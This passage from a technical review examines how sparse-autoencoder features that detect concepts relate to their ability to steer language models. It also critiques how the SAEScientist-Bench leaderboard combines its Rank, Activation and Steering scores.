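|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Steering towards joy at layer 27, the last layer in Qwen (numbering starts at 0), raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.021, about the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27. The confidence interval for that increase just includes zero, although a larger test of single layers found a similar effect of 0.194.

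The point at which the model chooses its words may explain why a feature can detect an emotion but fail to steer it. According to the logit lens, the word for the target emotion typically first appears among Qwen's 50 likeliest next tokens at layer 23. Slightly earlier, the state already represents the emotion but not yet as particular words, so later layers can still build on an added vector. No layers remain to do this after layer 27, but a probe doesn't need them, so it can still work well there.

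The separation is less clean than it looks in the table. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 to 0.55. The team had decided in advance to count a correlation below 0.30 as a dissociation, and no model's was that low, so the evidence for a separation is the distance between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering. MiniCPM also fits the explanation poorly. Its best layer for probing comes early, and steering it towards joy at four layers had almost no effect.

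The evidence is mixed on how a sparse autoencoder feature's layer affects steering. Arad and colleagues found most output features in late layers. But in *Look Before You Steer*, 73 of 75 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B could raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, compared with about half at layer 36. The results may differ because the tests measure different effects. A late feature can directly raise the probability of one token, while changing how the model responds to a whole request probably requires more processing by later layers.

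### Effects that change with the context

A feature always adds the same decoder direction, but later layers may process it differently in each context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the changes all pointed in the same direction, the feature would have a consistent effect that a steering vector could reproduce.

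Few features had a single consistent direction. The team studied features involved in recalling which country a city is in, and features that were active in nearly every prompt of tasks such as copying an earlier word. Across three kinds of autoencoder, only 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data for the analysis had a single consistent direction, as did 3 of the 239 features from the other tasks. The country features had more orderly effects overall. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of these features had effects that stayed mostly within a few directions.

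A copying feature has no fixed word to promote, so its effect should vary with the prompt. It may help the model repeat "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These features can still have a large effect on accuracy. In a task where the model had to find the right label in the prompt, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

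Steering doesn't always require a consistent effect on individual tokens, though. A Portuguese feature should promote different words in a poem about moonlight and in an explanation of HTTP, and the benchmark's judge would count both as Portuguese. Hoang and colleagues also found no clear pattern for 56% of the country features with enough data. Their results show that a feature's effect on one prompt is a poor guide to the exact words it will promote on another, but they don't show that most features can't steer.

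Labels based on activations can mislead too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied features whose strongest activations suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning text in which a model points out that it is an AI. Steering these features switched the output to a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and to a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B.

Sometimes steering only confirms what the activations had already suggested. Tan and colleagues report that steering with GLM-5.2's feature for clinical symptoms makes Gemma introduce itself as a patient. The feature also had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which the agent measured during its search but wrongly dismissed as negligible. Both results suggest that the feature represents a type of document.

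### When a concept is split over several features

Feature splitting can also weaken steering. If a dictionary splits "tax filing" across several features, each may detect its part accurately, but steering with it may add only part of the input later layers require to produce a tax document.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this from methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods score every feature by how differently it activates on texts with and without a behaviour, and keep the highest scorers. In one test, the team combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100. The team also found low-scoring features that closely resembled the direction of a probe for the behaviour, and suggested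 that splitting had separated them from similar features with higher scores.

Liu and colleagues then changed the selection to include the nearest neighbours of high-scoring features, giving less similar neighbours less weight. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, method and task, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them and by 4.5 points at most. These gains fit the idea that splitting hides useful features. However, the team compared whole sets of features, so the results don't show how well any one overlooked feature steers.

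Splitting may even make a feature easier to steer with, because similar features have similar decoder directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding a vector of length 160 along one also moves the state by 96 along the other. A feature that detects only a small part of a concept could therefore still steer towards much of the rest. *Look Before You Steer* found that features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller steering scales. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required scale was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations are too weak to set a scale for a particular feature, and the study covered only features that make a model refuse requests.

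Features that serve the same function don't always have similar directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe three that were nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. A search for features with similar directions would not have linked the three.

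### Features that steer but seldom fire

A feature can also steer the model towards a concept it fails to detect, because adding the feature's direction doesn't involve its encoder. If a feature's activation threshold were raised until it never fired, its decoder direction would steer the model exactly as before. Feature absorption could have a milder version of this effect, since a "math" feature that stays off on algebra might still steer the model towards algebra. The "hair" feature shows a mismatch for single tokens, since none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are on its list of promoted words.

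A feature's effect can also be missed when its activation is measured at the wrong token. Many studies record activations only at the last token, just before the model answers. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models that Guo and colleagues tested, about a third of the selected features seemed irrelevant by this measure, although the gradient showed that removing them from the whole prompt would affect the answer. Almost none of these features fired at the last token. A feature that fires on an earlier word can still influence the answer because later layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. SAEScientist-Bench avoids this problem by using a feature's three highest activations anywhere in the text.

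Even among features that fire, the one with the strongest statistical link to a task may have little effect. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's internal state only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

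Some features bring out a concept only when subtracted. *Many Are My Names* reports that negative steering with some features for narrative text induces the model's assistant persona. A search for features that fire on the assistant's replies could easily miss these, and SAEScientist-Bench wouldn't reward an agent for finding one, because it steers only by adding features.

The benchmark's agents are also unlikely to find features that steer towards a concept but never fire on it, because they can search only by activation. Finding one would require searching the decoder directions, for example with the logit lens.

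## How far the scores agree across many features and dictionaries

A feature can detect a concept and fail to steer towards it, but we can know why this happens without knowing how often the two scores disagree. If they agreed closely, researchers could often skip the steering test, which is slow. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang and colleagues took 8 to 12 minutes to score one dictionary's interpretability and 15 to 23 hours to score its steering on the same hardware.

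### Ninety dictionaries, compared two at a time

Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity. The architectures differ mainly in how they select which features stay active. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active per token in the sparsest and about 820 in the densest.

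The team drew 100 random features from each dictionary and gave each feature two scores. The interpretability score is a form of detection score. A language model describes the feature, then uses that description to judge whether each of 14 new passages activates it, and the score is the share it judges correctly. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if none of those activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" gets 71%. The steering score is AxBench's harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency ratings, which runs from 0 to 2. The judge took the concept to look for from the feature's automatic description.

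Both scores depend on the same description. If it is wrong, the guesses will be poor and the steering judge will check for the wrong concept. The scores should therefore agree somewhat even if interpretability does not affect steering.

To compare the two orderings of the dictionaries, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b, which counts pairs. A pair is concordant if the same dictionary is ahead on both scores, and discordant if each is ahead on one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

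$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_1)(n - t_2)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of pairs that tie on the first and second score. The result is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The six Portuguese features from Tan and colleagues form 15 pairs. One pair ties on the Activation score, because two features score 100, and three pairs tie on the Steering score, because three features score 0. The other 11 pairs are concordant, so $\tau_b$ is $11/\sqrt{14 \times 12}$, or 0.85. For the three real-estate features, one pair is concordant, one is discordant and one ties on AUROC, so $\tau_b$ is 0.

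Across the 90 dictionaries, Kendall's $\tau_b$ between interpretability and steering scores is 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable dictionary is also the better one for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs.

The agreement is much closer among sparse dictionaries:

| Active features per token | $\tau_b$ | Pairs in the same order, if none tie |
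|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| about 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| about 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 dictionaries, and only the first value is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Each row also combines dictionaries from all three models. Qwen's dictionaries steer better on average than those of either Gemma model, so differences between models may account for some of the agreement.

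The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, which is well below the overall 0.298. Part of the overall agreement may come from sparsity. Sparser dictionaries had more interpretable features, and if they also steered better, the two scores would agree across the full set. Jørgensen and Hansen provide some evidence against this explanation, since sparsity made little difference to steering in their tests of Gemma Scope dictionaries. However, they used labelled data to choose features, while Wang and colleagues drew them at random.

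### Selecting features by their effect on the next token

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were hiding a stronger relationship. To filter them out, they devised Delta Token Confidence, which measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. The model reads the words "From my experience," once normally and once with the feature amplified by a factor of ten. If $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token, then

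$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{amplified}} + \ln p_{\text{normal}}$$

If amplification raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.10. If amplification lowers the probability to 0.05, $\Delta C$ is 1.39. The method favours large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score of Arad and colleagues, it doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so a feature can qualify without promoting tokens related to its description.

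For each dictionary, the team formed several sets of features with extreme values, tested how well each set steered and kept the best. This raised the average steering score from 0.15 to 0.34, compared with 0.26 for selection by output score. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the team picked the set by its steering score.

Selecting features with the new method gives scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher in the three models than selecting them with the output score, or about 30% higher on average. The paper describes the new method as 52.52% better, but that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the new method's gain was 146% and the output score's was 75%. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and architecture.

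After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell almost to zero ($\tau_b$ = 0.082, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22). In the 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues had instead correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found −0.069. They conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the features that matter for control.

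This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The interpretability score is still an average over the 100 random features, while the new steering score comes only from the selected ones. The result shows that a dictionary's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its selected features steer, but leaves open whether the selected features' own interpretability matters for steering.

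Selection can also weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of the data. School marks predict university grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because few admitted students have low marks. Similarly, selecting features by something related to steering could leave dictionaries with nearly equal steering scores.

In the published averages, selection widened the range of steering scores across the 15 combinations of model and architecture. The average scores ranged from 0.113 to 0.194 before selection and from 0.143 to 0.516 after it. The interpretability scores didn't change. A narrower range therefore doesn't explain the lost correlation, but noise might. Some of the candidate sets had only one to five features from each extreme, so chance affects their scores much more than it affects an average over 100 features.

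A separate test in the same paper avoids this problem because it doesn't first select features for their effect on the output. Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% most interpretable features. Their average steering score was 35% lower than that of all the evaluated features in Gemma-2-2B, 19% lower in Gemma-2-9B, and 10% higher in Qwen. Individually, highly interpretable features range from useless to very good at steering, and the quarter of features that steer best span almost the full range of interpretability.

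One possible reason is that the easiest features to describe often respond to a particular word. One description in the study includes "the word 'from'". A language model can easily predict when such a feature fires, but it's hard to write an answer that is noticeably more about "from".

A high interpretability score may also be too easy to achieve. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, argue that a high average score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has recovered anything the model learned or uses in its computation. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones.

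### Detection and steering on AxBench

AxBench measures detection by AUROC, so its results are a more direct comparison of selectivity and steering. Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, publishes a leaderboard for each task. Both use 500 concepts and average over up to four combinations of model and layer. In April 2026, each had 12 entries, and these eight methods were on both:

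| Method | Source of the direction or feature | Detection AUROC (place) | Steering score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | average state with the concept minus average state without it | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (7) |
| Probe | a trained linear classifier | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (12) |
| ReFT-r1 | training for both detection and steering | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (4) |
| Prompt | none, only written instructions | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (2) |
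| SAE-A | the feature with the best AUROC on labelled examples | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (9) |
| LAT | the main direction of differences between pairs of states | 0.712 (8) | 0.127 (10) |
| SAE | the feature with a matching automatic description | 0.695 (9) | 0.165 (8) |
| PCA | the main direction in which states vary | 0.652 (10) | 0.105 (11) |

The leaderboard labels the steering figures as win rates, but some entries exceed 1, and the figures for sparse autoencoders match AxBench's 0-to-2 scores.

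The probe drops from second place in detection to last in steering, and DiffMean drops from first to seventh. Prompting moves up from fourth to second. Of the 28 pairs among these eight methods, 17 are in the same order on both scores, which gives a $\tau_b$ of 0.21. Leaving out the probe raises $\tau_b$ to 0.52. The five best detectors are within 0.025 of one another on AUROC, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.894, so detection scores are little help in choosing a steering method once detection is nearly perfect.

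The two sparse autoencoder rows are the closest match to the task in SAEScientist-Bench because both methods look for a feature for a given concept. Choosing the feature by AUROC instead of by its description raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but barely changes the steering score, which goes from 0.165 to 0.157.

A probe can detect a concept well but steer badly. Suppose a concept adds $c$ to the first number of a state, and unrelated variation adds $n$ to both numbers, so that the state is $(c + n,\ n)$. The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels $n$ and leaves $c$. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept never changes. The difference between the average states with and without the concept points along (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the state. Similarly, Jørgensen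 and Hansen represent features with decoder directions rather than encoder directions, because a vector that reads a signal well may also reflect other things.

The probe doesn't rank last for every model. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, probe directions steered better than differences between averages on all three tasks. On Gemma-2-2B they were better on only one, and on the other two they barely improved on the unsteered model.

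### The dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Later work has shown that much of the autoencoders' weakness came from the choice of features. On the steering leaderboard, features filtered by output score average 0.508, ahead of DiffMean. That average covers only the two Gemma-2-9B layers, but DiffMean does no better on those layers.

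The 2026 paper by Jørgensen and Hansen, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, is an explicit partial rebuttal. They calculate the share of a Stack Exchange post's tokens on which a feature fires, and treat a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a certain tag. They score these predictions with a version of F1 calibrated as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, which penalizes false positives heavily. They then run the steering test on the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

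The features Jørgensen and Hansen chose steered well even without the filter for output score. They keep only the best matches, so concepts without a good feature drop out. This doesn't necessarily contradict the SAE-A result, because SAE-A has to supply a feature for each of 500 concepts, even when the dictionary has no good one.

Easier labels may also have helped, since tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many AxBench concepts. But prompting improved with these labels too, so they wouldn't explain why the gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone. Most of the remaining gap in the overall score must therefore come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking a feature's label than for controlling a deployed system.

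Steering with many features at once can also compete with simple baselines. Liu and colleagues tested four ways of selecting features by their activations, in two models and on three tasks. Without the neighbour-based improvement described earlier, these methods had higher success rates than steering with the difference between average states in 20 of 24 comparisons. All four exceptions were on one task in Gemma-2-2B. As more features were added, the success rate rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

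HyperSteer is the only leaderboard entry that scores above prompting, and its lead is narrow in the two settings where both have results (0.742 against 0.731, and 1.091 against 1.075). But HyperSteer is a network trained to produce steering vectors, so we can learn little from its success about features in a dictionary.

### Where separation does predict steering

The strongest evidence that separation predicts steering comes from vectors calculated as the difference between two sets of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested such vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction, and when the individual pairs differed in similar directions.

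Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they calculated the difference $\mu$ between the average states for desired and undesired answers. Their main measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio:

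$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{V_+ + V_-}$$

Here $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the total variances within the two groups. When each data point is a single number and the groups are equal in size, this is half the square of Cohen's d. The team measured steerability as the slope of a line relating the model's preference for the desired answer to the steering multiplier.

The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. It was still 0.74 with a control for either the dataset or the layer, although the rank correlation was only 0.56 with the control for dataset.

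Part of this correlation could come from the length of the steering vector $\mu$. A longer $\mu$ raises the ratio and, unless the researchers rescale the vector, gives a larger push at the same multiplier. But a second measure, the average cosine between $\mu$ and the differences within individual pairs, doesn't depend on the length of $\mu$, and it correlated with steerability almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. So length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

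Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested why separation might matter, using artificial data in which they knew the true direction of the concept. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely $\mu$ matched the true direction. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that good separation is a sign that the examples have isolated the right direction. The experiments with real models measured only preferences between fixed answers, so strong steering by this measure might still produce poor free text.

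There is also contrary evidence for sparse autoencoder features, though it comes from a driving model rather than a language model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the features that responded most, those whose activation rose more after an edit also tended to increase braking more when amplified. A driving model has to brake for all three, so the link between detecting them and acting on them is unusually close.

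### What each study compares

These results use different statistics, which exaggerates the disagreement. Kendall's tau ($\tau$) is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation for the same data. If two scores are normally distributed, $\tau$ corresponds to a correlation of $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$. The correlation of 0.76 for datasets then corresponds to a tau of 0.55, almost the same as the tau for the sparsest of the 90 dictionaries.

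| What is compared | Measure of detection | Agreement with steering | Approximate $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dictionaries | interpretability | $\tau_b$ = 0.298 | 0.45 |
| 15 sparsest dictionaries | interpretability | $\tau_b$ = 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 8 methods on AxBench | AUROC | $\tau_b$ = 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Datasets and layers | signal-to-noise ratio | $r$ = 0.76 | 0.76 |

The remaining differences make sense given what each comparison varies. Bhattarai and Alhanai vary the concept and the layer but keep the method fixed. Their setup also has two advantages that sparse autoencoder features lack. The first is that the vector they add is the one whose separation they measure. The second is that their two sets of examples differ in the answer given, and the steering test measures the preference between answers of the same kind, so the direction is linked to the model's output from the start.

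AxBench instead keeps the concepts fixed and varies the method. A concept that is easy to detect may also be easy to steer towards, which would produce a high correlation across datasets. But that correlation wouldn't help anyone choose between a probe and DiffMean for the same concept.

Interpretability and steering scores can agree across dictionaries but disagree across the features within each one. Suppose dictionary A has one feature that scores 0.9 on interpretability and 0.3 on steering, and another that scores 0.8 and 0.5. Dictionary B has one that scores 0.6 and 0.1, and another that scores 0.5 and 0.3. Dictionary A has the higher average on both scores, but within each dictionary the less interpretable feature steers better. Similarly, more interpretable dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B tend to steer slightly better, with a $\tau_b$ of 0.22, but selecting the most interpretable features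 within them lowered the steering score by 35%.

An agent in SAEScientist-Bench has to choose between features for one concept in one dictionary, and none of the large correlations comes from that comparison. The closest evidence is mixed. SAE-A found much better detectors without improving steering, while $\tau_b$ was 0.85 across the six Portuguese features and 0 across the three real-estate features. Three of the Portuguese features were poor detectors and failed at steering, whereas all three real-estate features detect listings well. Selectivity may therefore help an agent reject bad candidates but be much less useful for choosing among good ones.

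## The overall score: combining measures that disagree

A leaderboard needs one number per agent. Tan and colleagues get theirs by averaging the three scores with equal weights:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{\text{Rank} + \text{Activation} + \text{Steering}}{3}$$

They average the result over the 20 tasks and then over three complete runs. The three scores don't share a scale, since Activation and Steering have a maximum of 100 while Rank can approach 200.

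### How the ten agents did

The last column below leaves out Rank and averages the other two scores, with each agent's new place in brackets. The ± values are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall | Without Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 | 78.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 ± 1.87 | 61.59 (1) |
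| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 ± 0.41 | 60.44 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 ± 2.20 | 60.84 (2) |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 ± 1.01 | 60.79 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 ± 5.42 | 58.73 (6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 ± 0.61 | 54.61 (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 ± 0.86 | 60.10 (5) |
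| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 ± 2.80 | 53.69 (9) |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 ± 2.62 | 54.57 (8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 ± 7.40 | 51.95 (10) |

The best agents come close to the reference features on Activation but score only a little over half as high on Steering. Kimi K3 is 19.7 points behind the reference overall. Steering accounts for 9.2 of those points, Rank for 8.6 and Activation for 2.0. Stronger models have appeared since Tan and colleagues ran these tests, so the table no longer shows what the best agents can do.

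The top three agents are within 0.8 points of one another, which is too close to rank them. Kimi K3 leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.41 points, but with three runs each, that difference has a standard error of about 1.1. Kimi K3's lead of 8.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 varied so much between runs that three new runs could plausibly put it anywhere from second to sixth.

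Tan and colleagues also report results using only the run with the best Steering score on each task. Grok 4.6 then rises from 31.47 to 46.00, still well below the reference. An agent couldn't make that selection, because it has no access to the steering results.

Similar totals can come from different searches. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted the reference feature in 24 of its 60 investigations, almost as often as Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 measured the reference and then chose something else in another 27, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine. In 21 investigations, Sonnet 5 had the reference in its search results and never tested it. Writing more probe texts didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 came first with about 39 per investigation, while GPT-5.6 Sol came seventh with 115.

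Tan and colleagues check the overall score against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, and find a rank correlation of 0.8. The comparison covers only four models. Four of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random order would reach that level one time in six.

### What Rank does to the Portuguese result

GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, 49607, has an overall score of 64.24, compared with 95.00 for the reference. The two tie on Activation, and 49607 steers slightly better, which raises its overall score by 1.25 points relative to the reference. The gap comes entirely from Rank, where 49607 scores 3.97, lowering its overall score by 32.01 points. Its Rank score is low because it fires faintly compared with the rest of the dictionary.

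Claude Opus 4.8's feature, 27283, separates the texts and steers less well than 49607. Gemma also follows instructions less well with it, averaging 3.05 out of 4 compared with 3.53, though this rating doesn't enter the overall score. Feature 27283 still has the higher overall score, 68.9, because it gains 8.9 points on Rank and loses 4.2 on Activation and Steering.

Someone who wants a prominent feature might accept that result, but the formula also permits results that are harder to defend. If a Portuguese feature had the highest possible Rank score (185.7) and separated the texts perfectly but had no effect on what Gemma writes, its overall score would be 95.2, just above the reference. A feature that ranked second on every text in any language would get 57.8 from Rank alone, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's average over the whole benchmark.

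This happens because an average lets a strength in one score make up for a weakness in another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which sets how much of one quantity makes up for losing a unit of the other. With equal weights, one point of Rank offsets one point of Steering. The resulting rates seem unlikely to be ones anyone would choose deliberately. For example, if a feature's mean rank slips from 13 to 15 against a reference at 13, it loses 7.1 points of Rank. To lose as much on Activation, it would have to put three or four more pairs of texts in the wrong order, and to lose as much on Steering, its ratings would have to fall by nearly six points in total over the 20 instructions.

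### Equal weights and unequal influence

Although the three scores have equal weights, Rank can affect the agents' order most because it varies most between agents. The best and worst agents differ by 28.4 points on Rank, 10.9 on Steering and 9.6 on Activation. After division by three, Rank can separate two agents' overall scores by up to 9.5 points, and each of the other scores can separate them by at most 3.7.

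Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so averages their scores. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, the index has a squared correlation of 0.78 with publications and 0.016 with each of the other two. Giving all three scores the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlations are 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, because the two related scores reinforce each other.

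Both effects are present in the benchmark. A standard way to measure them is the effective weight, which is the share of the composite's variance that comes from one component:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_i x_i,\ y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}, \qquad y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a component score, $w_i$ its stated weight and $y$ the composite. The stated weights are a third each, but across the ten agents the effective weights are 63% for Rank, 19% for Activation and 17% for Steering.

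Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, which equals the squared correlation between a component and the overall score when the relationship is linear. Its values are 0.91 for Rank, 0.88 for Activation and 0.58 for Steering. Activation does much better on this measure because, although it adds little variation of its own, agents with high Activation scores tend to do well on the other two components. On both measures, the overall score reflects Steering least, although the agents fall furthest short of the reference on Steering.

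Leaving out one score at a time makes the difference concrete:

- Without Activation, all ten agents stay in the same order.
- Without Steering, Opus 5 passes Kimi K3 by less than 0.02 points, and Opus 4.8 passes Grok 4.6.
- Without Rank, GPT-5.6 Sol moves from seventh to fifth, and its gap to the leader shrinks from 8.5 points to 1.5. Opus 5 drops from second to fourth.

One remedy is to standardise each score before averaging, by subtracting its mean across agents and dividing by its standard deviation. GPT-5.6 Sol then comes sixth, and Sonnet 5 passes Opus 5. But standardising doesn't remove the correlations, and it makes each agent's result depend on which other agents took part.

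Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, adjust the weights until every component has the same correlation with the composite. Applied to these ten agents, their formula gives Activation a negative weight, so an agent would lose points for finding more selective features. This happens because Activation correlates so strongly with the other two scores that the formula has to subtract it to bring its correlation with the composite down to theirs. Paruolo and colleagues likewise found that, in most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights could give the components their stated importance.

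The choice of tasks also weights the overall score. The benchmark has eight tasks on professional documents, six on languages, four on specialised reports and two on everyday topics. Kimi K3 has the highest overall score on professional documents, at 82.7, and the lowest of all ten agents on specialised reports, at 53.1. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie for the lead on reports at 71.5, and Grok 4.6 leads on languages with 54.5. If the four categories counted equally, Opus 5 would rank first, about one point ahead of Kimi K3.

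### Averaging ranks across metrics

Another way to put different measures on one scale is to replace each score with a place in an order. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do this in InterpAgent, a system of agents that finds features and refines written explanations of them. It scores every candidate explanation of a feature on seven metrics, which are detection, fuzzing, a rating of how well each example fits the explanation, similarity between the explanation and the examples, a language model's overall judgement, a significance test and Cohen's d. The candidates are then put in order on each metric, and the explanation with the lowest mean rank wins:

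$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_7}{7}$$

Here $r_1$ is the explanation's place on the first metric, $r_2$ its place on the second, and so on. Tied explanations each get the average of their places. InterpAgent can also run a steering test, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking. An explanation can therefore rank first without any evidence about what the feature does to the model's output.

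These ranks compare a handful of candidates with one another, unlike the benchmark's Rank score, which uses a feature's place among all 131,072 in the dictionary. They remove the problem of unequal spread, since every metric places the candidates from first to last. But they introduce a new one, because adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others. Suppose explanation A beats B on four metrics and B beats A on three. Then someone adds C, which comes last on the first four metrics and between B and A on the other three:

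| | Place on four metrics | Place on three metrics | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 2 | 1.43 |
| B, against A only | 2 | 1 | 1.57 |
| A, with C added | 1 | 3 | 1.86 |
| B, with C added | 2 | 1 | 1.57 |

A was ahead and now B is, although no measurement of either has changed.

In InterpAgent's published results for one feature in a Gemma 2 model, the two leading explanations are "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". When only these two are compared, they tie, each winning on two metrics and drawing on three. Adding the first refined explanation, about pharmacology and geometry, puts the coding explanation ahead, 1.86 against 1.93. Adding the fourth refined explanation instead puts the medical one ahead, 1.71 against 1.79.

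With all six candidates, the coding explanation leads 2.29 to 2.57. This lead depends on counting nearly the same evidence twice. The significance test and Cohen's d both compare activations on examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature, and they rank the candidates identically for this feature. Without the significance test, the medical explanation leads 2.33 to 2.42. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't rely on the leading explanation here. InterpAgent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports the competing explanations, which seems right.

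Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem when comparing algorithms over many datasets. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. When they replaced one competitor, ResNet, with another, STSF, the method DrCIF moved from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it in mean rank. The difference between the two also became statistically significant, although neither method's accuracies had changed. They also note that mean rank ignores the size of wins and losses, so many tiny wins can outweigh a few large defeats.

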